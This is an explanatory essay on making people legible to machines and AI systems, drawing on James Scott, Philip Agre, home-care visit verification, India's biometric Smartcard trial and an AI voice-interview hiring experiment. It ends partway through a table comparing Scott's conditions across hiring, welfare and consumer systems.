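# Making humans legible to AI systems and what is lost in the process

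## What it means to be legible to a machine

Legibility, in political science and the study of technology, is how easily a distant institution or system can identify, record and compare people. A tax office can find someone with a fixed surname and a street number much more easily than someone the neighbors call "the tall one by the mill." Usually somebody has to describe people in a standard form before an outsider can deal with them, and the form leaves out most of what the neighbors know. The term comes from James C. Scott, a political scientist who studied how states govern. It has since spread to writing about software, because software also needs standard forms.

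In *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), an essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound, Scott describes a small road between the towns of Durham and Guilford in Connecticut. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. Both names work for people who know the area, because each tells them where the road goes. But several other nearby towns have their own Durham Road, so an injured driver who gives an ambulance dispatcher that name hasn't said enough to be found. State maps therefore call the road "Route 77", which lets a stranger find it among thousands of others.

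Legibility is always relative to whoever is trying to understand. In *Legibility as a relationship*, David R. MacIver measures it by the work one party must do to understand another, and adds that power affects which party adapts. Two merchants who trade often will settle on common weights and measures, but a merchant who deals with a government adopts the government's measures, because the government is stronger and has thousands of other merchants to deal with.

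"Machine-readable" is a narrower term than "legible", and describes information that software can process without a person interpreting it first. An old man's daughter can read a scribbled note about his bad night, but software may need someone to pick "Sleep: poor" from a menu. Software can now do much of this conversion itself. *Seeing Like a Data Structure* (2024) argues that people no longer have to make things legible by hand, or even look at the result, because AI tools can build a picture from raw data and other tools can act on it. A person may then be legible to a system even though the official in charge of it understands very little about the person or the system.

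### Privacy, surveillance and explainability

Privacy overlaps with legibility but is different. It concerns, roughly, who has access to a person and to what they would rather keep to themselves. A burglar who reads a diary invades the diarist's privacy without making the diarist more legible to any institution. A man may not mind giving a clinic his date of birth, but once he gives it in the right format, the clinic can match him to every other record it holds. In *Privacy, Visibility, Transparency, and Exposure*, the legal scholar Julie Cohen (2008) objects to picturing privacy as a matter of being seen. She points out that institutions create labels such as "at risk" and "no-fly" and then sort people under them, rather than discovering the labels by observation.

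People usually picture surveillance as watching. In *Surveillance and capture* (1994), the computer scientist Philip Agre traces that picture to the secret police and contrasts it with what he calls *capture*, the practice of reorganizing an activity so that a computer can track it as it happens. Cohen's account weakens the contrast somewhat, since in her view surveillance also fits people into existing frameworks. The remaining difference is that under capture, the people being recorded do part of the work themselves by acting in ways the computer can register.

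Research on explainable AI works in the opposite direction, trying to help people understand why a model produced a given output. A bank could understand its scoring model perfectly and still have a badly inaccurate picture of the applicant.

### What people have to do

People make themselves legible to machines in roughly four ways. They identify themselves, with a fingerprint on a phone or a face at a border gate (in some places, families now need a face scan to get food rations). They report in fixed fields, such as the compulsory box for a surname, although Scott notes that most Europeans had no permanent surname until at least the fourteenth century and that Iceland still does without them. They carry sensors or live among them. *Infrastructural Surveillance* (Gekker and Hind, 2019) argues that self-driving cars cannot operate without monitoring their passengers and surroundings. And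 they behave predictably. A pedestrian who uses the crossing is easier for such a car to handle than one who steps out between two parked vans. This demand for predictability is easy to miss because nobody signs an agreement to meet it.

One American system, electronic visit verification, involves all four. A 2016 law requires states to use it to check that home-care workers paid through Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, turned up and did the work. It affects an estimated 4.8 million disabled and older people. For *Impact of Electronic Visit Verification (EVV) on Personal Care Services Workers*, Miller, Breslin and Chapman (2021) interviewed twelve clients and eight workers in Ohio, Illinois and Texas. Workers keyed in an identity number and a service code, some clients confirmed the visit by voice, some devices reported their location, and everyone had to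 keep to the approved hours. Twenty interviews are too few to show how common a given problem is, but they show in detail what happens when people use such a system day to day.

### Capture, step by step

Agre (2001) divides capture into five stages in *Changing Places* and uses a lending library as his example, but home care shows more of what is lost.

Suppose an aide, Dolores, visits Walter Pruitt every weekday at nine. He is 81 and has had a stroke. One Tuesday he has slept badly and needs the toilet the moment she comes in. He would rather walk to the mailbox than shower, though he has not managed the walk since spring. Dolores agrees because she thinks the walk will do him more good. Over breakfast she notices that he is chewing only on the left side. They talk about his late wife, whose birthday it is. Dolores records some of this in her paper notes, which her agency is about to replace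 with a drop-down form.

**Analysis.** An analyst studies the activity and reduces it to the things a database will represent and the actions that change them. In the library, these are patrons and books, and checking out, returning and declaring missing. In the visit, they are aide, client and visit, and a short list of tasks. The form can now record a breakfast but not the noticing that went on during it, because noticing is not a listed task. The real system was even less detailed, since all the workers and clients in the study by Miller and colleagues said that every kind of personal care went under a single code. AI can now do the analyst's job in some settings. *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces* (2026) uses a model to divide a recording of someone's computer use into "atom" actions and then infer what the person was trying to achieve.

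**Articulation.** Next the analyst writes a grammar, a set of rules that generates every sequence of actions the institution permits. Agre means this in the exact sense of formal language theory. For Mr. Pruitt's visit it might run as follows, where the upright bar means "or":

- visit → clock in, one or more tasks, clock out
- task → type, outcome
- type → bathing | dressing | toileting | meal
- outcome → completed | refused

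This leaves a good deal of freedom. Mark Carrigan (2023), in *How platforms shape the parameters of agency*, quotes the writer Ben Tarnoff, who uses Agre to explain that people on social media feel free because they can combine the permitted units endlessly, much as English speakers combine words. Dolores can likewise enter breakfast before or after toileting, and as many tasks as she likes. But she cannot enter Tuesday's trade of a shower for a walk. The system records the shower as "bathing, refused" and does not record the walk, so a man who made a sensible decision with his aide appears to be declining care. Someone at the agency chose the label "refused", and such choices are seldom neutral. Lucy Suchman (1993), in *Do Categories Have Politics?*, argued that systems designed around a fixed classification of what speakers intend carry an agenda of discipline and control over an organization's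 members.

**Imposition.** The grammar now gains force, and people have to arrange what they do to fit it. Payment is an obvious way to enforce this. Washington DSHS's *Electronic Visit Verification*, a manual page from the state's social services department, tells agencies to include electronically captured details of each visit in their claims. From this stage on, the form changes the visit itself. Dolores clocks in before she helps Mr. Pruitt to the toilet, because a late entry could hold up her pay. This detail draws on accounts given to Miller and colleagues: one client described putting off an immediate need so that the worker could log in on time, and others said the problem often arose when the client needed the bathroom. Another worker in the study had a client who would sometimes phone from a church event and ask her to come an hour later. The worker wrote the usual hours on her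 paper timesheet, which the electronic system no longer allowed. Strictly speaking, the paper entry was false and an auditor would be right to object, but it let the client stay at church.

**Instrumentation** means that devices record the activity, sometimes from the day the grammar takes effect and sometimes much later. Dolores's phone logs its time and position, which shows that a phone registered to her was near the right address at 9:02, but not whether anybody got any help. One worker whom Miller and colleagues interviewed had to log in within 100 feet of a set location. When she switched to an app on her own phone, the voice check sometimes failed to pick up her client, who had a speech impairment. Dolores's form does not list such limits, though a record can. *Activity Frames* (2026), a scheme for turning people's screen activity into a memory for AI agents, attaches to every record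 a list of what the recorder systematically misses, and leaves out intent on the ground that code cannot observe it.

**Elaboration.** As the records pile up, people find further uses for them, which Agre calls both good and bad: giving advice, controlling quality, evaluating performance, marketing, and surveillance. The agency first uses Dolores's entries to pay her. Later it uses them to compare her with other aides, and later still to train a model that predicts which clients could manage with fewer hours. People who use the model's output will read something into three refused baths in a month, but they can't find out about the mailbox, because the form had no place for it. *Working against the Clock* (Alexandra Mateescu, 2024), which draws on interviews about visit verification, found that clients leave such trails even when the declared aim is to check on workers. The records can also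 help workers. *Exploring Data-Driven Advocacy in Home Healthcare Work* (2025) describes a two-month trial in which home-care workers recorded data on their own jobs for use in advocacy, and were more open to sharing it with employers than their advocates had expected.

### Why builders want it

With the grammar above, the software can receive exactly eight task entries, four types times two outcomes, and a programmer can test every one of them. Paper notes can be worded in endless ways, and software could misread any new wording. Checking is also faster, since a program can compare a clock-in with a schedule at once, while an inspector would have to telephone Mr. Pruitt. An agency that wants to know which of two clients needs more help can also compare two columns of entries more easily than two diaries.

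One reason for visit verification was that federal investigators had opened more than 200 cases of fraud and of harm or neglect to patients between late 2012 and 2016. Another was that congressional budget analysts projected savings of $290 million over ten years. Some of the people Miller and colleagues interviewed welcomed the checks because older clients with cognitive limitations cannot easily monitor a worker themselves. Agre describes a tradeoff in which a system can do more when its designer imposes more structure, but someone has to supply that structure, and the effort can slow down the work the system is meant to support.

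### Proxies and two kinds of error

A designer who does not want to impose a fine-grained grammar can settle for a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something harder to measure. For more than a century, French tax assessors counted a house's windows and doors to estimate its size. Peasants responded by building houses with as few openings as possible, which, Scott says, damaged the health of the rural population for generations. Agre discusses a milder case, a public display that took a passer-by's glance as a sign of interest in the topic on screen, where a wrong guess does no harm. He expected trouble once the choices became significant. They are significant in visit verification, which affects pay and uses a phone near a house as a proxy for care inside it.

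In a hypothetical example, aides claim 10,000 visits, 200 of which never took place. The state pays only if the aide's phone was within 100 feet of the client's home at clock-in. Suppose 95 percent of the real visits pass that test, and so do 20 percent of the false ones, because some aides drive to the home and clock in from the car without making the visit. The state then refuses to pay for 490 real visits and pays for 40 that never happened. Refusing someone who is entitled is an *exclusion error*, and paying or admitting someone who is not is an *inclusion error*.

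The rule gets 94.7 percent of the visits right, but of the 650 claims the state refuses, 490, or about three in four, came from people who had done the work. Real visits so heavily outnumber false ones that even a small failure rate among them produces more refusals than fraud does. If widening the limit to 1,000 feet let 99 percent of real visits and 60 percent of false ones pass, exclusion errors would fall to 98 and inclusion errors would rise to 120. As long as some aides have to meet clients at the doctor's and some people filing false claims are willing to drive to within the limit, no distance brings both to zero, and somebody has to decide which mistake is worse. The budget is a poor guide to that decision, since a refused claim lowers spending whether or not the visit took place.

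### The values at stake

Alignment means getting AI systems to act in accordance with human intentions and values. Legibility matters to alignment because the people who run a system usually have to define its target using what is in the record, such as fewer unverified visits or fewer refused baths. A system can meet such a target while Mr. Pruitt does worse, and nobody who looks only at the record could tell.

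One value at risk is choosing for oneself, as he did when he preferred the mailbox to the shower. Another is getting what one is entitled to, which the 490 refusals put in doubt. A third is the freedom to live in ways the designer did not have in mind. *An app to track home health care aides has unintended effects*, from the radio program Marketplace, describes an aide and her client who stopped for a meal on the way back from a late doctor's appointment. The aide clocked out there, and the next morning her agency called to ask, "Why are you clocking out at Pizza Hut?" In a 2020 survey by the National Council on Independent Living, a disability organization, a third of respondents said that they had stayed home more since visit verification began. The council opposed the system, so its respondents may not be typical, but they gave a specific reason, which was that an outing might look like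 fraud and cost somebody wages.

People also need to be able to correct the system. A worker in the study by Miller and colleagues had a device that clocked her out two or three minutes late, but she could fix the time on a maintenance website. Mr. Pruitt's case is harder because "Bathing, refused" is accurate but incomplete. The form has no field for the reason, so there is no error he could ask anyone to correct.

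Writers on the subject take four broad positions. Defenders of machine-readability hold that large institutions need standard records to serve strangers fairly, and that this benefit usually justifies the loss. Critics who follow Scott reply that simplification destroys local knowledge on which the institution depends, as German foresters found after they replaced mixed woodland with rows of spruce. Some philosophers object that forcing people into a readable form can wrong them even when the system works as intended. A more hopeful group expects the conflict to shrink, because more capable AI will be able to work with people without first fitting them into a standard form.

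## The case for making people machine-readable

Defenders of machine-readability often begin with people whom an institution cannot identify. Suppose a widow in an Indian village is entitled to a pension. If the government cannot tell her from somebody using her name, it has to send the money through a person who says he knows her, and she has to hope he is honest. *Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2016) cites case studies in which as much as 70 to 85 percent of the money meant for the poor never reached them.

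People who cannot read can also lose their votes. Muralidharan and colleagues cite research by the economist Thomas Fujiwara showing that electronic voting machines in Brazil got around this problem and in effect gave more people with little education a vote. Similarly, a clinic that cannot match a patient to her records may not know that she is allergic to penicillin. Doing without a record is much easier for people who need nothing from the institution that keeps it. Machines are not always harder to use than paper, and someone who cannot read will find a fingerprint easier to provide than a PIN.

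Defenders also want to limit what officials can do unobserved. India's rural employment guarantee promises every rural household 100 days of paid work a year. In the state of Andhra Pradesh, a local official called a Field Assistant recorded who had turned up, and the wages went to post office accounts. In practice many workers, especially those who could not read, handed him their passbooks, and he withdrew everyone's cash and shared it out in the village. If a worker had earned 100 rupees, he could report 150, pay her 90 and keep 60. He could also report work by a woman who had done none, collect her wages and never tell her. The researchers call such people "quasi-ghosts", because they exist but see neither the work nor the money. (Plain ghosts are names with nobody behind them.)

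Scott's readers tend to value local knowledge. The Field Assistant had a lot of it, presumably including who could read and who was likely to complain. A record that somebody else can check takes away some of the power this knowledge gave him. It may also take power from decent people, such as the home-care aide who wrote down her usual hours so that her client could stay at church. Defenders of such records have to show that the first effect is bigger, and in Andhra Pradesh there is unusually good evidence that it was.

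### The Smartcard trial

In 2010 the state was about to introduce biometric "Smartcards" in eight districts with a rural population of about 19 million. Muralidharan and colleagues persuaded it to set the order by lottery. Of 296 subdistricts, 112 got the cards first and 45 got them last. The researchers compared these two groups. The other 139 subdistricts came in between, which left time to survey the last group before its cards arrived. The final survey, in 2012, covered 8,114 households.

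To collect her pay, a worker put her card into a machine and scanned a randomly chosen finger. If the scan matched the print stored on the card, she got her cash and a printed receipt. The state also moved payments from the post office and local officials to banks, whose contractors hired women living in the villages to hand out the money. So the trial tested a new way of identifying people and a new payment organization at the same time.

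These are the main results that Muralidharan and colleagues report:

| Outcome | Without Smartcards | Change in areas assigned Smartcards |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collect a wage payment | 112 minutes | 22 minutes less |
| Wait between work and pay | 34 days | 5.8 to 10 days less |
| Household's weekly earnings from the job guarantee | 146 rupees | 35 rupees more |
| Share of job-guarantee wages lost to leakage | 30.7% | 12.7 points less |
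| Households doing job-guarantee work | 42% | 7.1 points more |
| Share of pension money lost to leakage | about 6% | 2.8 points less |

These are averages over everyone in the areas assigned to get the cards early, although after two years only about half of the payments in those areas went to people who had a card.

Government spending did not rise measurably, so the researchers infer that the workers' extra money came out of what officials had been taking. The 41 percent relative fall in wage leakage is less certain than the rest of the table, including the rise in workers' reported earnings, because many households held several of the job cards on which the state recorded work, and the researchers had to estimate how many. Its p-value is 0.11, meaning that if the intervention had no effect on leakage, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about one time in nine.

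Officials seem to have organized more work once they could steal less from it, although there was reason to fear they would organize less. Without Smartcards, 26 percent of the job cards with official payments belonged to households that existed but reported receiving nothing. Smartcards cut this share by 8.4 percentage points. The researchers suggest that an official who can no longer collect a woman's wages without her fingerprint may as well give her the job. The scheme's budget caps also made it hard for him to make up the loss by inventing new ghost beneficiaries.

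The fingerprints probably account for only some of these gains. In villages that had switched to the new system, people without cards saved as much time as people with them, so the faster service probably came from paying people closer to home. Leakage fell only among cardholders. This comparison is weaker than the main one because individuals did not receive cards at random, but it suggests that machine-readability reduced theft without shortening queues.

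The scheme was also cheap. It cost about $4 million a year for the job guarantee, and the researchers value the workers' saved time alone at $4.5 million. They put the annual reduction in wage leakage at $38.5 million.

### Losses that an average can hide

A good average can conceal people who lost badly, so the researchers also ranked households in both groups from worst to best on each of the main outcomes. They found that the Smartcard group did at least as well at every rank.

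This is reassuring, but it does not rule out losses for individual households, because the household at a given rank may not be the same one as before. Suppose five households used to receive 0, 100, 100, 100 and 100 rupees. After the cards arrive, the household that got nothing receives 120, because nobody else can draw its wages any more. Three of the others also go up to 120. The fifth now gets nothing, because the scanner cannot read a laborer's worn fingertips. Although that household has lost its entire payment, the payments ranked from lowest to highest are now 0, 120, 120, 120 and 120, which is equal or higher at every rank, and the average has risen from 80 to 96. As Muralidharan and colleagues acknowledge, no experiment can identify the effect on an individual household.

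One result in the trial might look like such a loss. In the villages that had switched, households without a card earned 55 rupees a week less from the job guarantee than households in the comparison areas, and were 12 percentage points less likely to have worked on it. The researchers think this is because people who seldom do such work have little reason to enroll for a card. That is plausible, since cardholders earned 152 rupees more than the comparison households, while the average gain across these villages was only 37, so active workers were almost certainly more likely to enroll. But the figures cannot rule out that some people wanted work and missed it for lack of a card.

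The evidence that the cards were popular has a similar gap. Ninety percent of the job-guarantee workers asked, and 93 percent of the pensioners, preferred the new system, though most of them also worried that the card reader would fail. But the researchers asked only people who had used a card or at least enrolled for one, so the sample excluded anyone who had tried to enroll and failed.

A manual override probably protected these people. Somebody without a card went to the same payment point, where the woman in charge looked up the name on a paper list and paid in cash. Cardholders could also get their money when the machine broke down or their prints did not match. Muralidharan and colleagues at first saw the override as a loophole, and it did have a drawback, since about one household in nine on the job-guarantee lists was a ghost and the cards made no clear difference to that. They came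 to suspect that the override was why the feared exclusions had not appeared. The state accepted some inclusion errors to avoid exclusion errors.

The trial is therefore strong evidence for fingerprint checks that come with a way around them, but much weaker evidence about fingerprint checks alone. A later trial in the state of Jharkhand tested a stricter check. The first trial also complicates the use of complaints as evidence. Local officials, who were losing money, passed many more bad stories about the cards than good ones to their superiors, and the state nearly scrapped the project in 2013. A government that hears about a pensioner whom the scanner rejected therefore has to consider who reported the case. But the report may still be true, and the pensioner may still be unpaid, whatever the official's motives.

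### The same interview for everyone

Recruiters have discretion too. Even when they follow the same guide, they may differ in which questions they skip and how soon they give up on an applicant. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) tested what happens when an AI asks the questions. They worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that hires entry-level customer service staff in the Philippines. Between March and June 2025, the firm received 70,884 applications and found 67,056 eligible. The experiment randomly assigned 40,103 of these applicants to an AI voice agent and 13,557 to a human recruiter, and let the remaining 13,396 choose.

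The AI told applicants at the start that it was an AI. It then worked through the same guide as the recruiters, asking its own follow-up questions. A human recruiter made every hiring decision after reviewing the interview and the results of a standardized test.

The AI-interviewed applicants did better:

- 9.73 percent got an offer, against 8.70 percent of those whom a human interviewed, a relative increase of 12 percent.
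- 6.62 percent started the job, against 5.63 percent, an increase of 18 percent.
- 5.42 percent were still there a month later, against 4.62 percent, an increase of 17 percent.

So for every thousand applicants, about eight more were in work after a month. Sixty-one percent of the firm's recruiters had predicted that the AI's interviews would be worse. The review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) also gives 18 percent for retention, from a newer version of the study, *Voice AI in Firms*. In that version, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report that the people hired were no less productive.

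Their explanation is "adaptive standardization". When many recruiters ask slightly different things, some of the differences between applicants' records come from the recruiters. An AI can remove some of that noise by asking everyone much the same questions while still responding to their answers. The transcripts fit this account. Half of the AI's interviews covered ten or more topics, compared with a quarter of the recruiters'. Recruiters also ended about 25 percent of their interviews early because the applicant failed some requirement, such as living near enough, while the AI did so in about 7 percent.

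The explanation is less secure because recruiters judged their own interviews after conducting them, but judged the AI's from a recording and transcript. Some of the benefit might come from separating interviewing from judging, which a firm could do without AI. Recruiters may also have been more lenient toward interviews they had not conducted, though the extra hires would then probably leave sooner. Of the applicants who accepted an offer, 60 percent of the AI group were still employed after a month, compared with 57 percent of the other group. Recruiters also gave the AI's interviews less weight and relied more on the language test, which is a little odd if those interviews were so informative.

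Applicants did not seem to mind being interviewed by an AI, and 78 percent of those who made a choice picked it. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, an article from the business school where Jabarian works, suggests that they expected a fairer and more standardized interview, or found it convenient. Convenience could explain a lot, since the AI was available immediately and at any hour. In a survey, applicants rated the two kinds of interview about equally overall, though the AI's felt less natural. Gender discrimination was reported by 3.3 percent of those interviewed by the AI and 6.0 percent of those interviewed by a human, a large difference, but one based on only 84 people who felt discriminated against.

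Here too the average includes some failures. In 5 percent of the AI's interviews the applicant refused to continue, and in another 7 percent the system broke down. The firm still gained overall after counting these cases, but that doesn't help a good candidate whose call dropped. When applicants were given a choice, those who chose the AI had slightly lower test scores, and Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* reports, from an experiment of similar size at the same firm, that offering the choice changes who gets hired.

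The result may not generalize, since it comes from one firm, one country and one kind of job. Jabarian also took an unpaid advisory post at the firm after the study ended. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) describes another kind of automated interview, which is replacing face-to-face interviews and in which applicants submit their answers through an online platform with no interviewer. Both systems give the employer a standard record of each applicant. But the voice agent let people talk more or less as they would to a recruiter and then standardized what they said, while the platform gives them nobody to talk to, so the good results for the voice agent may not carry over.

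### Safety and standard inputs

A machine that can hurt people needs testing before anyone relies on it, and its builders can only test it against inputs they have thought of. Hospital software can check a drug against the barcode on a patient's wristband before a nurse gives it, but it cannot check the drug against "the lady by the window". An ambulance dispatcher likewise needs "Route 77" and not "the Durham Road". Losing local names and descriptions matters little when a mistake might kill someone.

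A 2026 essay from the venture capital firm Amplify Partners describes a similar case in radio. By the mid-1910s, amateurs, broadcasters and the military in the United States were transmitting over one another, and the airwaves were almost unusable. The government then divided the spectrum into bands. This nearly pushed the amateurs out, but they fought for a licensed service with its own frequencies, and later showed that short waves, which the industry had dismissed as worthless, could cross oceans.

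This evidence is historical, not experimental, and the rules it describes were fairly narrow, governing only the frequency people transmitted on. The safety argument is strongest in cases like that, where the machine requires a single, identifiable input, and it weakens as the list of inputs grows. Employers make a similar case for wearable safety sensors, but there it is harder to separate what the device requires from what the employer would like to know.

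### Have Scott's readers overlearned the lesson?

Scott's account of state schemes that failed became very popular in the technology industry, and some writers think his readers took too much from it. In *High Modernism made our world*, a 2024 essay in the newsletter Programmable Mutter, the political scientist Henry Farrell argues that modern life depends on the simplification Scott criticized. The title uses Scott's term for the ambition to redesign all of society on rational lines. Governments and long-distance markets cannot take account of everything particular about each person, so they work with categories and standards, and what now counts as an acceptable life depends on the results. Farrell notes that Scott granted this, somewhat grudgingly.

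Farrell admires Scott and does not play down the disasters, including Soviet collectivization and China's Great Famine. But he complains that Scott offered no alternative as good as his criticism. Almost nobody wants to return to a society that runs on peasant knowledge, and most peasants don't either. Farrell quotes the economist Suresh Naidu, who thinks that people cannot take Scott too seriously and still hope for a complex, technologically advanced society. On this view, the sensible project is to build better simplifications.

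That argument seems right, but it is about standard records in general. A person can depend on street numbers and tax codes and still reasonably object to a drop-down menu that records a walk to the mailbox as a refused bath. Somebody has to say which simplifications are worth having, and Farrell's essay mostly leaves that open.

Amplify Partners gives a more definite answer. It argues that legibility works when the people affected can negotiate it and when the boundary of a category can be measured. Its best example is the rule for home-built aircraft. In 1952 the American aviation regulator created a category with lighter requirements for planes whose owners had done most of the construction themselves. Builders know whether they have met that standard, and their association has defended the category ever since. Amplify's main example of failure is encryption, which the government put on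 the same export list as fighter jets without negotiating with the people affected. In 1995 MIT Press published the source code of one banned program as a book, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into computers.

The Andhra Pradesh cards don't fit this scheme very well. The state designed them from above, but most users were glad to have them. Radio amateurs and aircraft builders were also organized and technically skilled, and could make trouble for a regulator. A pensioner with worn fingertips has much less bargaining power, so her protection depends on whether somebody thought to keep the paper list.

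## The case that simplification destroys knowledge it depends on

The Smartcards probably shut few people out because staff could work around the scanner. James C. Scott argues that large schemes generally depend on help of this kind, from knowledge and habits that their own records leave out, and that they fail when they drive it away. He made the argument in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), a book about forests, farms and cities with almost nothing in it about computers. It runs roughly as follows:

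1. An institution that governs from a distance cannot take in everything about a place, so it works from a simplified record.
2. The record keeps what the institution wants to measure and leaves out most other things.
3. Some of what it leaves out is necessary for the result the institution wants.
4. A powerful institution goes on to rearrange the place to match the record, and so gets rid of things it never recorded.
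5. The place then stops producing the result the institution wanted.

Few people dispute that institutions simplify, but there is disagreement about how often they leave out something necessary and who has enough power to rearrange a place. The conclusion is that the scheme fails by the institution's own standard, so someone could reject it and still think the scheme treats people badly. If the conclusion is true, the people in charge have a reason to care about local knowledge even if they have no interest in local people.

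### The German forests

Scott's main illustration comes from Prussia and Saxony in the late eighteenth century, where officials wanted a steady income from the forests and needed to know how much wood the forests held. In one method, assistants walked side by side through a sample plot, carrying nails in five colors, one for each size of tree, and put a nail of the matching color into every tree they passed. They then subtracted the leftover nails of each color from the number they had started with to find how many trees of each size the plot contained. Tables converted the sizes into a volume of timber.

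The count left out nearly everything the villagers used the forest for. They fed leaves to their animals, picked fruit, cut branches for fencing and made medicine from bark and roots. The omission did little harm while the foresters were only counting, but they then began growing a forest that would be easier to count. They cleared the underbrush and replaced the mixed woodland with rows of Norway spruce or Scotch pine, all the same age. A crew could work in such a forest with few instructions, and an official could predict the harvest from a table.

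The economist J. Bradford DeLong (1999) writes in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, a review that praises much of the book, that the first plantings brought their owners large profits for about a century. Much of this success came from the old forest. The first spruces, which took about eighty years to mature, grew in soil that generations of rotting leaves and wood had enriched. The second generation had only the nutrients that the first had left. By then the foresters had removed the dead wood, and many of the insects, birds and mammals had disappeared with the underbrush, so fewer nutrients returned to the soil. Trees of the same age also knocked one another over in storms, and a pest that fed on spruce could spread through the whole forest.

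Scott quotes a German forester, Richard Plochmann, who put the loss of production at 20 to 30 percent over two or three generations. Foresters eventually tried to restore some of what they had removed by hanging nesting boxes for birds and bringing in ant colonies, which local schoolchildren often looked after.

Plochmann's figure compares later plantations with earlier ones. A plantation that had lost a quarter of its yield might still have produced more saleable timber than the woodland it replaced, so the case doesn't prove that the foresters should have left the woods alone. But they did fail by their own standard, because they had set out to get a constant yield. Their tables recorded timber but not beetles, so they could not have found the mistake there until the timber ran short.

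### Practical knowledge

The foresters mostly lacked knowledge of ecology, which nobody understood well at the time. In Scott's cases about people, what is lost is usually practical local knowledge, which people learn by doing and can seldom write down in full. Scott calls it by the Greek word *metis*. In one of his examples, Squanto, a Native American, supposedly told settlers in New England to plant corn when the oak leaves were the size of a squirrel's ear. In a cold spring, an almanac's fixed planting date would be too early, but Squanto's rule would still work because the oak leaves would come out late too.

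That rule fits in a sentence, so somebody could type it into a database. But the farmer also has to know when to ignore it, perhaps in a low field that floods every May, and the exceptions may be endless.

Work-to-rule protests are good evidence that organizations depend on such knowledge. Scott describes Paris taxi drivers who, when angry with the authorities, all obeyed every article of the traffic code and brought traffic to a standstill. *Seeing Like a Data Structure* applies this to offices, where the work is never as routine as the written procedures suggest. Scott argues more generally, in a line DeLong quotes, that formal order is "always and to some degree parasitic on informal processes". The home-care agency that gives Dolores a drop-down form may likewise be relying on her to notice that Mr. Pruitt chews on one side. If the agency shortens her visits to the time the listed tasks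 take, he may end up in the hospital with an infected tooth without the agency knowing why.

### Four conditions for disaster

Most simplification does not end in disaster. Scott thinks that the worst cases combine four things:

- a simplified administrative order, such as a map or a register, that officials use to remake what it describes
- a high-modernist ideology, with great confidence in what experts can plan
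- a state with the power and the will to impose the design
- a society too weak to resist.

Tanzania had all of them to some degree in the 1970s. Between 1973 and 1976, Julius Nyerere's government moved five million farmers and their families into new villages, where it hoped to provide schools, hospitals, clean water and tractors, and to collect taxes. Many villages stood beside all-weather roads, on land that did not suit the farmers' crops. People now lived too far from their fields to watch for pests, and crowding encouraged cholera and livestock epidemics. Scott blames a fixed idea of what a modern village should look like, which he described as almost immune to contrary evidence, "like a religious faith" (quoted by the critic Rob Horning in *The slovenly wilderness*).

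The damage could have been worse, but the government was fairly weak, and farmers ran away, smuggled goods and complied slowly. So power and resistance come in degrees, and resistance may even protect planners from some of the consequences of their own plan.

### From maps to models

In 2021 Ali Alkhatib, a fellow at the Center for Applied Data Ethics, applied Scott's argument to machine learning in a paper called *To Live in Their Utopia*. Scott compares the foresters' records to abridged maps, and Alkhatib treats a trained model as another such map. The model can only relate the things in its training data to one another, so it has to account for every difference between people using the columns in that data. In *Utopia and loose threads*, a post about the paper, he imagines somebody with $8 whose neighbors have $250,000. The reason may be that this person's ancestors were slaves, but a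 model with no way to represent that will attribute the difference to a ZIP code or something similar.

An incomplete record can be harmless to someone who knows what is missing. Alkhatib's step counter had a two-week gap, but he knew that he had just moved and was in quarantine, so he could mostly ignore it. If a health insurer used the same numbers to set his premium, he would have to find someone at the company who was able to hear his explanation and allowed to act on it.

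Alkhatib thinks the serious harm begins when an institution uses the map to decide what happens to people and they cannot challenge it. VentureBeat's *Center for Applied Data Ethics suggests treating AI like a bureaucracy* (2021) quotes his claim that AI systems "exhort us to live in their utopia", meaning a world where whatever the model leaves out has no standing. If designers ignore transgender identity when they train a model, for example, the system in effect requires trans people to shed an identity they can't shed. Online notes on the paper, also titled *To Live in their Utopia*, quote his warning that when influential people use such a map to change the world, its omissions "become targets of erasure", as the underbrush literally did.

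He also argues that even if developers removed the bias from a dataset and reviewed all the code, the system could still drift away from reality once it was in use if the people it misjudged had no way to object or leave. In a later post, *AI Kremlinology*, he says the harm is possible because people are stuck inside the system, often against their will, and no one faces consequences when it makes a wrong decision.

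Both are close to what Scott says about strong states and weak societies, but Alkhatib's version differs from Scott's in who bears the loss. The foresters lost the timber they wanted. A company whose model misjudges trans applicants may lose nothing it cares about, particularly if it has plenty of other applicants. Its system can then do a lot of harm without failing by the company's standard, and the company will need some other reason to fix it.

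In *Seeing Like a Data Structure*, the computer scientist Barath Raghavan and the security writer Bruce Schneier argue more broadly that data structures, the formats in which programs organize information, now do what state categories used to do, only faster and almost everywhere. Students learn to build these structures through repeated exercises, usually without encountering the messy situations the data will describe. Companies then break an activity into pieces and connect them through software. A ghost kitchen, for example, cooks only for delivery, under the name of a restaurant that may not exist. Its cooks know only what is on the order, whereas a diner cook may know that one of the regulars can't stand onions.

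In an essay on AI and bureaucracy, Irimia and Foster see more continuity, because they argue that states have always relied on record-keeping technology to simplify and control society. Both views could be right, since an old method can do new damage when it becomes easier to use.

But many of Raghavan and Schneier's examples of failure differ from the forest. Amazon drivers hung phones in trees to trick the company's software. Songwriters moved their choruses forward to suit Spotify, and a restaurant in New York named itself Thai Food Near Me. In these cases, people understood the system and exploited it. This is a problem for the operator, because its records no longer mean what they used to, but no practical knowledge has disappeared.

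Raghavan and Schneier also argue that trying to run society through rigid systems was always going to fail. This is hard to reconcile with their view that modern institutions were largely an improvement on what came before. Perhaps they mean that such systems worked until society became too complex, but they give no way to tell when that happened.

### Where the conditions hold

Scott was writing about states that could send soldiers. A firm can't do that, so it isn't obvious that his conditions apply to most AI systems. Roughly, they hold as follows:

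| Condition | A firm's hiring tool | A welfare agency's system | A consumer app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified order | Yes: scores and standard applications | Yes: eligibility fields and identity checks | Yes: interest categories |
| High-modernist ideology | Sometimes | Sometimes, though the aim may just be to save money | Sometimes |
| Power to impose it | Weak for one firm, strong if most firms use the same tool | Strong, as nobody else pays the benefit | Weak, except over people who earn a living there |
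| Inability to resist | Fairly high, as applicants seldom learn why they failed | High for a claimant alone, lower if courts or reporters take an interest | Low for most users, who can delete the app |

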